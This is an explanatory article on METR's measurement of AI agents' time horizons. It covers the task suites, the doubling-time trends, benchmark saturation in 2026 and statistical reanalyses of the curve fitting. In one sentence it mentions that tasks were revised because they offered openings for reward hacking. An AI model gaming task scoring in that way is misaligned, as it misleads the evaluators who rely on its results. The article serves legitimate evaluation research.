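The intervals are this wide mainly because tasks with the same human time differ widely in how hard they are for AI models. A suite that happens to contain many easy tasks will raise every agent's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend over time than in any one agent's horizon. For the same reason, two agents can have overlapping intervals even when one clearly did better on the same tasks.

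The interval doesn't account for errors in the human times or for the possibility that the logistic curve has the wrong shape. In its March note, METR found that other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the date its developer announced it, and fits a straight line. A straight line means that horizons multiply by the same factor over equal periods. With TH1, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

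The earliest and latest models in the series give a rough check on the doubling time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That 3,300-fold increase is between 11 and 12 doublings in about six years, or roughly one every six months. The fitted line gives a slightly longer doubling time because o3 was well above the line.

METR also tried fitting the trend with a straight line and with a hyperbolic curve, which would approach infinity at a particular date, but an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better. METR did not use an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because horizons had shown no sign of slowing. With data from only the early part of such a curve, small differences in the data can greatly change the estimate of where it levels off.

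There were already signs in 2025 that progress had sped up. When Kwa and colleagues left out the SWAA tasks and looked only at 2023 to 2025, growth was about 20% faster than over the whole period.

### TH1.1: new tasks, different horizons

When METR updated TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Many of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or openings for reward hacking. The number of tasks with a human time of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

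METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and some changed substantially. The table gives four of the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. METR's final TH1 estimate for o3 was 94 minutes, lower than the 110 in Kwa and colleagues' paper.

| Model | Change | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
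| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes with no change to the model. METR had also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. But when METR ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, each model's two horizons differed by at most three minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

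Anyone comparing two models should therefore use horizons from the same suite. On TH1.1, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times as long as GPT-5's. Taking GPT-5's horizon from TH1 and Opus 4.5's from TH1.1 would give a ratio of 2.3 and overstate the progress between the two models.

The new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131, because the estimated horizons of older models went down and those of newer ones went up. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different mix of difficulties, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different trend. Over the whole period since 2019, the estimated doubling time stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse the TH1 figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

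More long tasks made the estimates for the best models less uncertain. The top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. The improvement did not last long, because the next generation of models completed many of the new tasks too.

### Saturation in 2026

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results in February 2026. The model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

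To find the task length at which success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including many that the agent usually fails, but Opus 4.6 failed too few. When METR resamples the suite, some versions contain hardly any of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, and the curve fitted to them reaches 50% only far beyond the length of the longest task. The interval therefore extends much further above the estimate than below it.

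Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that 12 hours was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee argues that nobody could tell whether the increase showed that progress was accelerating, as many people thought, or was a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR warned at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

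A few tasks strongly influenced the 12-hour figure. About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from removing the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which are all public. On one of these, which involves training a small language model to chat, Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run.

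Opus 4.6 may have scored well because it had seen the public tasks during training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine, because the RE-Bench tasks are optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. Either way, five of the 228 tasks changed the estimate by nearly five hours.

The best models' horizons also became sensitive to how METR fitted the curve. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong agent, most of the data come from tasks shorter than its horizon. A shallower curve through those data falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the 50% horizon comes out too long. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 14.5 hours as the first published figure for Opus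 4.6.

Failures on easy tasks can have the same effect. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes. A steep curve would give it an almost perfect chance on such tasks, so each failure makes a steep curve fit much worse, and the fitting program produces a shallower one. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

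In this test, fixing the easy mistakes lowered the 50% horizon, so a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the agent had become worse. The 80% horizon rose, as one would expect. Opus 4.6's actual 80% horizon was a little over an hour, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas GPT-5's had been between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert lists at 16 hours or more. METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day. A horizon above 16 hours is good evidence that the agent can complete most of the suite, but not of how much more it can do.

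The 80% horizon is shorter, so it stays within the suite's range for longer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours. TH1.1 has many more tasks near 4 hours than near 16, but the 80% figure still depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In its March note, METR found that other reasonable curves could double that figure for recent models.

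METR's results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon, and METR says readers should not treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. A gap in the chart may mean that METR did not have time to test a model, or that it had no estimate it considered reliable.

### TH2

METR responded to saturation with TH2, which has much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues note in the full title of their TH2 report that the capabilities it covers "are getting harder to measure".

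Citing the technology publication The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

A work week here means about 39 working hours, since Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours. The phrase "can complete" also doesn't specify a success rate. If the figure is a 50% horizon, and that horizon is still four to six times the 80% horizon, as in TH1, the 80% horizon would be between six and ten hours. For a company that needs four successes in five, the relevant task length would then be about one working day.

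Faisal and Newsroom America both write that METR's original chart showed horizons doubling roughly every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the later TH1.1 estimate for models released since 2023. A doubling time of 3.6 months looks like an almost twofold increase in the speed of progress when compared with seven months, but hardly any change when compared with four.

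The table converts each doubling time into growth per year, assuming that the pace stays constant:

| Suite and period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| TH1, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| TH1, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| TH1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| TH1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| TH2 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

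Small differences in doubling time change a forecast greatly. A 39-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours in a year if it doubled every 131 days, and to about 680 hours, or four months of full-time work, if it doubled every 89 days.

Horizons seem to have kept growing at about the fast pace of recent years, much faster than the seven-month doubling time in METR's first paper. TH2's doubling time of 110 days is not clear evidence of a further acceleration, because it falls within the 95% interval for TH1.1's 131 days (107 to 161 days) and is longer than the 89 days that METR found on TH1.1 for models released since 2024.

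## Statistical reanalyses: whether the scale is even

METR's chart has a logarithmic time axis, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most readers will take the two as equal progress. METR makes the same assumption in its success curve, where each doubling of human time lowers an agent's log-odds of success by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the scale is even in October 2026, using METR's public results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They found that AI difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the scale. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, however, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones.

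### Letting the data set the shape

METR's formula puts log₂(t) directly into the success curve. Nguyen and Fithian replace it with a function, f, that converts human time into difficulty for AI:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b f(log₂ t)

Each AI has its own ability, a, but all 26 share the same b and f. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend or flatten but never fall. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each AI, and they predicted no better than the logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian think their spline predicted better because all the AIs share it.

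Their second model adds item response theory. It gives each task its own difficulty, θ, which can be above or below what its human time would suggest:

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

An AI's log-odds of success on the task are then a − bθ. Two tasks that both take people an hour can differ in difficulty, and tasks from the same family tend to be hard or easy together. Nguyen and Fithian get a success curve from this model by averaging the AI's chance of success over all the difficulties that tasks of a given length might have.

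The second model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to give the same result. If METR's runs were independent and the logistic curve gave the right probabilities, about 60% of the AI-task pairs would have the same result in every run, but 83% do. Eight identical results on one task therefore provide much less evidence than eight results on different tasks, and the model gives them less weight.

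A flexible curve nearly always matches the data it was fitted to better than a rigid one does, so Nguyen and Fithian scored the models on held-out tasks. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been held out once. Keeping each family in one group prevented models from being scored on near-copies of the tasks used to fit them.

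One of their measures was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result, so lower scores are better. If an AI fails a task, a prediction of 90% adds 0.81 to the score and a prediction of 60% adds 0.36. Another measure penalised confident mistakes more heavily, and two more covered only the 50% and 80% horizons. Combining these four measures with three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 scores.

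Both new models did better on all 12 than a logistic model with one steepness for every AI, which had outperformed METR's standard model on 11. Most of the improvement came from AIs in the middle of the range. For most individual AIs, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

A hypothetical example shows why a flat stretch matters. Suppose that each doubling of human time lowers an AI's log-odds of success by 0.1 between 3 and 30 minutes, and by 0.6 between 30 minutes and 5 hours. Each range covers a factor of ten, or 3.32 doublings.

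| Change in horizon | Gain in log-odds needed | Success at the longer time before the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 minutes | 0.33 | 42% |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 1.99 | 12% |

An AI with a 3-minute horizon already completes 42% of 30-minute tasks, so a small improvement raises its horizon to 30 minutes. Raising it from there to 5 hours takes six times as much improvement. Nguyen and Fithian's fitted curve has the same general shape, and they conclude that the first increase is much easier than the second.

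Horizons inside the flat stretch are also hard to estimate, because a few extra passes or failures can move the 50% point a long way. The new statistical models substantially changed the horizons of six AIs, mostly from GPT-4's generation, whose horizons METR had put between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs in the data, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch is not a reason to distrust the multi-hour horizons of 2026.

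Liu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from AI results alone and found that a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation. Each unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. This fit doesn't rule out the flat stretch, which covers only about four doublings, while the full set of tasks runs from about a second to 30 hours, or more than 16 doublings. A straight line can fit well over the whole range and still be wrong in that part of it.

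The flat stretch may come from the human times rather than the AIs. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are sound, so their analysis can't separate the two explanations. On short tasks, baseliners spent much of their time getting oriented, so a task listed at 15 minutes may contain little more real work than one listed at five.

The scale also may not stay even above 30 hours, where TH1.1 ends. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply on longer tasks, and that a straight-line model would not reveal either change. This matters for TH2 because some of its longer tasks are in that range.

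### Two plots for checking a time horizon

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is said to capture. For time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian break it down into five questions:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that people care about?
2. Can one number for ability and one for difficulty describe how AIs perform?
3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and have evaluators measured it well?
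4. Does human time predict how hard a task is for AI?
5. Is the relationship between human time and difficulty the same all along the scale?

The reanalyses assume that the answer to the first three questions is yes and offer two plots for checking the other two. Good results on both plots would therefore not establish that an AI could do a software engineer's job, because that depends heavily on the answer to the first question.

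One plot shows each task as a dot, with human time on the horizontal axis and estimated difficulty for AI on the vertical axis. The curve f runs through the dots, and the band around it shows how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. A dashed line has the slope at which human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty. Human time is a useful guide to difficulty where f is at least that steep. The curve is steep enough over the suite as a whole, but it is much flatter between 2 and 30 minutes.

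The other plot leaves out the horizon and shows the AIs' predicted success rates against their release dates, with a separate line for each of seven human times from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Widely spaced lines mean that human time distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together, so an AI that completes half of its 4-minute tasks also completes nearly half of its 15-minute tasks.

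Someone deciding whether to give an AI a one-hour job can read the AI's chance of success directly from this second plot. But the vertical axis uses log-odds, which few non-specialists know, and the exponential growth that made METR's chart famous is harder to see.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's ability, a, without converting it into minutes. After they stretched and shifted the ability scale to match METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. Oddly, their own time horizons matched METR's less closely. In effect, METR's straight-line model had placed the AIs by general ability on the whole suite, with labels in minutes that were somewhat wrong in the middle of the range.

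A given rise in ability adds the same amount to an AI's log-odds of success on every task, wherever on the scale it occurs, so equal distances on METR's chart represent roughly equal gains. The translation into human time is weak for AIs with horizons of a few minutes. Nguyen and Fithian think that if the relationship really is bent, the plotted quantity should not be called a "time horizon", though it would still be a useful measure of ability.

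### How much METR's own choices matter

METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions followed the removal of the penalty on steep curves, which had inflated recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Until then, the software had chosen each curve by maximising this:

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

Here β is the steepness of the curve. Subtracting its square is a form of regularization, a penalty that statisticians use to stop models from fitting noise. METR had no good reason to push the steepness towards zero. The penalty inflated strong agents' 50% horizons and tended to lower those of weak agents, and both errors exaggerated the growth between them. METR fixed the problem by changing the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

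METR then tried pulling each agent's slope towards the average across agents instead. Predictions for held-out task families kept improving as the pull got stronger. In the limit, every agent has the same slope, and this shared-slope model predicted better than any alternative METR tried. Nguyen and Fithian later used it as their baseline.

If all agents share one slope, the ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons is the same for all of them, so an agent's 80% horizon adds no information to its 50% horizon. The success of the shared-slope model suggests that the unusually wide gap between Claude Opus 4.6's two horizons is partly noise.

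The choice of curve matters most for Opus 4.6, because it failed few tasks. The table compares four curves before and after a rough correction for noise in the human times. METR made the correction by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise.

| Curve | 50% horizon | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate steepness for each agent | about 12 hours | 7 h 38 min |
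| Same, with at least a 0.5% chance of failure on every task | about 11 hours | 7 h 4 min |
| Logistic, shared steepness | about 8 hours | 7 h 51 min |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | about 11 hours | 6 h 49 min |

The corrected figures are much closer together than the originals, though METR warns against relying on them. Using only private tasks brings all four down to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. All of these estimates are well below the published estimate of 12 hours, but most fall within the published 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

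Other choices had smaller effects. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Dropping the SWAA tasks, or weighting all tasks equally, changed those horizons by less than 10%. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of curve.

### Ord's half-life

METR chose the logistic curve because it fits the data conveniently, and the curve does not explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of human time, however far into the task it has got. Its chance of success then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

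p(t) = 2^(−t / h)

The half-life, h, is the same as the 50% horizon. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them ruins the whole attempt. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If its success rate had a half-life of 59 minutes, it would complete about 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, whereas METR estimated 15 minutes.

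The hypothesis also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't produce two days' work by doing that twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it completes both days' work only 25% of the time.

Ord used the half-life to estimate horizons at high success rates. A 99% horizon would be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. At the seven-month doubling time current at the time, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. A doubling time of 3.6 months would shorten that lag to just under two years.

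One result in the 2025 paper did not fit a constant failure rate. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would give them a success rate of 6% at six hours and 0.4% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% as the prediction for 12 hours, which is the figure for six.) Ord suggested that people might be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, or that the curve might look flatter because it combined people of different ability.

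In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant rate. New fits to METR's data had used the Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to the half-life formula:

p(t) = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and appears to fall as the task goes on if k is below 1, so the longer an agent has lasted, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. The fitted k is below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and is about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents' failure rates probably decline too.

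The table applies the three curves to GPT-5, using METR's original 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a k of 0.6 for the Weibull curve.

| | Half-life | Weibull | METR's logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 25 minutes | 88% | 78% | 80% |
| Success at 1 hour | 74% | 66% | 66% |
| Success at 8 hours | 9% | 23% | 26% |
| Success at 40 hours | under 0.001% | 2% | 9% |
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 7 seconds | 29 seconds |

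The Weibull and logistic curves are almost the same from 25 minutes to 8 hours, where most of the useful data lie, but far apart at the extremes. The logistic fitted METR's data slightly better overall. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull as the more plausible starting assumption, but called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### Why the curve cannot show how agents fail

Ord's revised conclusion is about what happens during a single attempt, but METR's curve compares attempts at different tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a curve can't settle whether the conclusion is right.

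Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Its half-life is 8 hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones, and its failure rate is constant within each task.

| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% |

If the agent failed at a single constant rate, a 58% success rate at one hour would imply about 1% at eight hours. The average here is 25% because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

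Zhao proves that if a logistic curve's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the curve could have come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about a tenth, well below that threshold. Weibull fits with k below 1 are ambiguous in the same way, so they do not support Ord's revised conclusion either.

Repeated runs of the same task can help. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 84% for an easy task and 6% for a hard one, or 45% on average. This equals the agent's success rate on single runs of two-hour tasks because, with a constant failure rate, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run.

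Zhao generalises this into a formula, in which k now describes the failure rate within each task:

chance that two runs of length t both succeed = chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds

If the failure rate is constant during a task, k is 1 and the multiplier is 2. If the rate rises, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two separate one-hour runs are safer than one two-hour run, and the multiplier is below 2. If the rate falls, the multiplier is above 2.

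Zhao estimated the multiplier for each model from METR's run-by-run data. Runs launched together may fail together because of a shared computing fault, so the most careful estimate compared only runs from batches started at different times. For GPT-5 on TH1, the multiplier was about 1.2, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 1.4.

No model in the main analyses had an interval entirely above 2, so METR's data provide no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. The five strongest models on TH1 all had intervals entirely below 2, which points to rising failure rates. The evidence from TH1.1 is weaker. Only three of the five strong models that Zhao could test across batches had intervals entirely below 2, and none of ten models did when the analysis used all pairs of runs but only tasks with measured human times.

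These results rest on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent apart from the task's own difficulty, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be similar at every length. Zhao must also assume that a one-hour task is equivalent to the first hour of a longer one. If that is wrong, a multiplier below 2 may only mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than their human time grows.

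Zhao proposes telling these explanations apart by cutting the same task off at several points and running each version repeatedly. Until someone does this, we can't conclude from a time horizon that an agent gets worse, compounds its errors or gets better as it works.

### Ranking, trend and level

The broad ranking of models changes little from one method to another. METR's horizons and Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates rank the AIs in almost the same order. This also holds outside METR's tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a logistic curve and an exponential one like Ord's to AI results on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and the two curves gave closely matching rankings and roughly equal horizons.

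Adjacent models at the top of the ranking can still swap places under reanalysis. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, but Zhao's logistic fit to the TH1.1 data gave GPT-5.2 about 17 hours and Opus 4.6 about 11. Zhao used somewhat different rules for which runs and tasks to include. METR wrote in its January note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the previous best, 10% above it or 20% above it.

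The past trend is also fairly secure. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, built a separate item-response model of the TH1.1 results and found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's own estimate for models released since 2023 is 131 days, which is also 4.3 months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10%.

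Projections of the trend are much less secure. Moss found that four growth patterns fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. With steady exponential growth, the 50% horizon reaches one month of human work in September 2028 on average. With the faster accelerating pattern, it does so in November 2027, and if growth levels off, it almost never does. Kwa of METR replied that results going back to 2019 would probably count against some of these patterns. When Moss added results from the older models, the four patterns still fitted about equally well.

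The actual number of hours is the least certain part of the estimates. METR says that its error bars for 50% horizons have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the best models. The 80% horizons are more disputed. Moss at first argued that METR had calculated them for a task of typical difficulty, when users need the average success rate over all tasks of a given length, which very hard tasks pull down. By Moss's calculation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen one. METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

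Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve already includes the easy and hard tasks of each length, so it is closer to the random-task version. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong but stood by the lower figures. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's random-task figure was 5 minutes and METR's was 42. Barry had got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models, using a statistical model similar to Moss's. Barry suspected that much of the disagreement came from tasks whose human times are only estimates, because Moss's model treats errors in those times as real differences in difficulty.

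## Other ways to reach a human-comparable figure

All of these reanalyses use the human times that METR collected for its own tasks. Timing people on every new benchmark would be very expensive, so researchers have looked for figures that can still be compared with human work but need much less timing. BRIDGE and the Epoch Capabilities Index both reuse METR's human times. RE-Bench and the expenditure horizon instead compare what people and agents achieve with the same amount of time or money.

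### Predicting human time from AI results

BRIDGE, which Liu and colleagues published in February 2026, reverses METR's reasoning. If the time a task takes people predicts whether AI models fail it, then the models' failures should roughly indicate how long the task takes people.

The method starts with an item response model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

Here p is a model's chance of completing a task, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The method estimates θ, b and a from passes and failures alone. Liu and colleagues used results on METR's 170 TH1 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench, Cybench (cybersecurity competition challenges) and GDPval (tasks that professionals in 44 occupations wrote to resemble their own work).

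The estimated difficulties have no unit. But METR's tasks also have human times, so Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the two:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line then gives a human time for any task on the other benchmarks, even if no one has timed a person doing it. Each unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26, so a task three units harder than a one-hour task comes out at about 11.5 hours (2.26³).

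Two benchmarks can share a scale only if some models connect them, and few models do so here. Six models had results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, but only GPT-4o had results on both METR's tasks and Cybench. No model that attempted METR's tasks had also attempted MLE-bench or GDPval, so these two benchmarks are connected to METR's tasks only through models that also attempted SWE-bench Verified or Cybench. Liu and colleagues found that the order of task difficulties barely changed when they deleted half the results at random. This suggests that missing data has little effect on the order, but it doesn't show that the few connecting models are typical.

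### How accurate the predictions are

Cybench offers the best test because it records first-solve times, meaning how long it took for anyone to solve each challenge. BRIDGE's prediction was between half and double the recorded time for 92.3% of the tasks. The R² was only 0.45, so the predictions captured the rough length of the challenges much better than the differences between them. They were still more accurate than estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions. Those estimates put the tasks in roughly the right order but were consistently too long.

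Liu and colleagues tested only the Cybench tasks that at least one model had solved, because a task that every model fails has no reliable difficulty estimate. BRIDGE is therefore least useful for the very hard tasks that evaluators most need to add. First-solve times also show how long the fastest competitor took, whereas METR averages the times of its successful baseliners.

On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions increased with the annotators' four time bands. This is weaker evidence because the bands are guesses, and they did not always match the times METR measured for a few of the problems.

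In BRIDGE, Liu and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.5 first among the models in their data, with a 50% horizon of about two hours. They based its placement only on its SWE-bench Verified results. METR estimated the same model's horizon on TH1 at 4 hours 49 minutes.

### The circularity in BRIDGE

Liu and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every six months, which they described as independent validation of METR's trend. The validation is only partly independent, because BRIDGE's hours come from METR's human times. If those times were all half as long as they should be, BRIDGE's hours would be too.

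BRIDGE's theoretical argument for the straight line also relies on METR's trend. It argues that if ability rises steadily over the years while METR's horizons grow exponentially, then ability must rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. BRIDGE then uses the line to show that horizons grow exponentially, which the argument already assumed. However, the line fits METR's tasks well, and BRIDGE estimates the rise in ability from models' results on several benchmarks. It therefore adds some evidence that progress has been steady, but very little about how many hours that progress amounts to.

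A more serious problem is that BRIDGE assigns a long human time to any task that AI agents often fail, whatever the reason. For example, agents failed every attempt at the five-minute commenting task in METR's own repository. If a benchmark contained many tasks like this, BRIDGE's estimates would imply that it contained many hours of skilled work.

BRIDGE derives its time estimates from the models' failures, so models will appear to fail more often on longer tasks even in a field where human time is unrelated to AI difficulty. Anyone applying BRIDGE to a new field has to time some people to find out whether the two are related there.

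AI results also can't show where a task belongs within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. BRIDGE's most common predictions for both SWE-bench Verified and GDPval fall within that stretch, between 4 and 15 minutes.

### An index with no human unit

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which resembles BRIDGE but uses a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its result on each task:

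score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α is high if a small improvement in capability takes models from low scores to high ones. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

The index's main advantage is that it provides a much longer and broader record than any single benchmark. GPT-2 would score zero on the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, while o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an early benchmark. Neither test can rank all three models, but a chain of overlapping benchmarks between the two can. The index is also cheap to produce, since it reuses published scores and requires no baseliners.

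In exchange, readers lose the unit. Epoch AI calls absolute index values "meaningless by themselves". It set the scale by arbitrarily giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Readers can tell that a model scoring 155 is better than GPT-5, but not what it can do.

Benchmark scores and comparisons between well-known models can make the index more concrete without using hours. Epoch AI publishes curves showing the score that a model with a given index value should get on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues also compare gaps between models with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and found that o1-mini was better than GPT-4 by half that gap. But this comparison helps only people who have used both GPT-4 and GPT-5, and their impression of the gap may reflect speed or price.

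A single number also leaves out specialisation. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

### Turning the index into hours

To convert capability into human time, Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had also measured. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the 50% horizon, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. With the horizon in minutes, the line is:

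horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The table applies the formula to five of their capability scores and adds METR's estimates from TH1. The comparison is not an independent test, because the line may have been fitted partly to data from some of these models.

| Model | Capability (C) | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 59 minutes |
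| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

The formula gives horizons of roughly the right size, but it ranks o1 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while METR found the reverse. Small errors in capability (C) also become large errors in hours, because an increase of 0.1 in C lengthens the horizon by 45%. Ho and colleagues' top ten models were all within about 0.2 of each other, a factor of two in hours, so mapped horizons are a poor way to choose among leading models.

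Later predictions missed by similar amounts. Aigazine reports that Epoch AI used the index to predict horizons of 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimates were about 6 hours and 4 hours 49 minutes, respectively. The mapping had an R² of 0.92, but a high R² is easier to reach when horizons range from seconds to hours, and predictions for individual models can still be off by nearly a factor of two.

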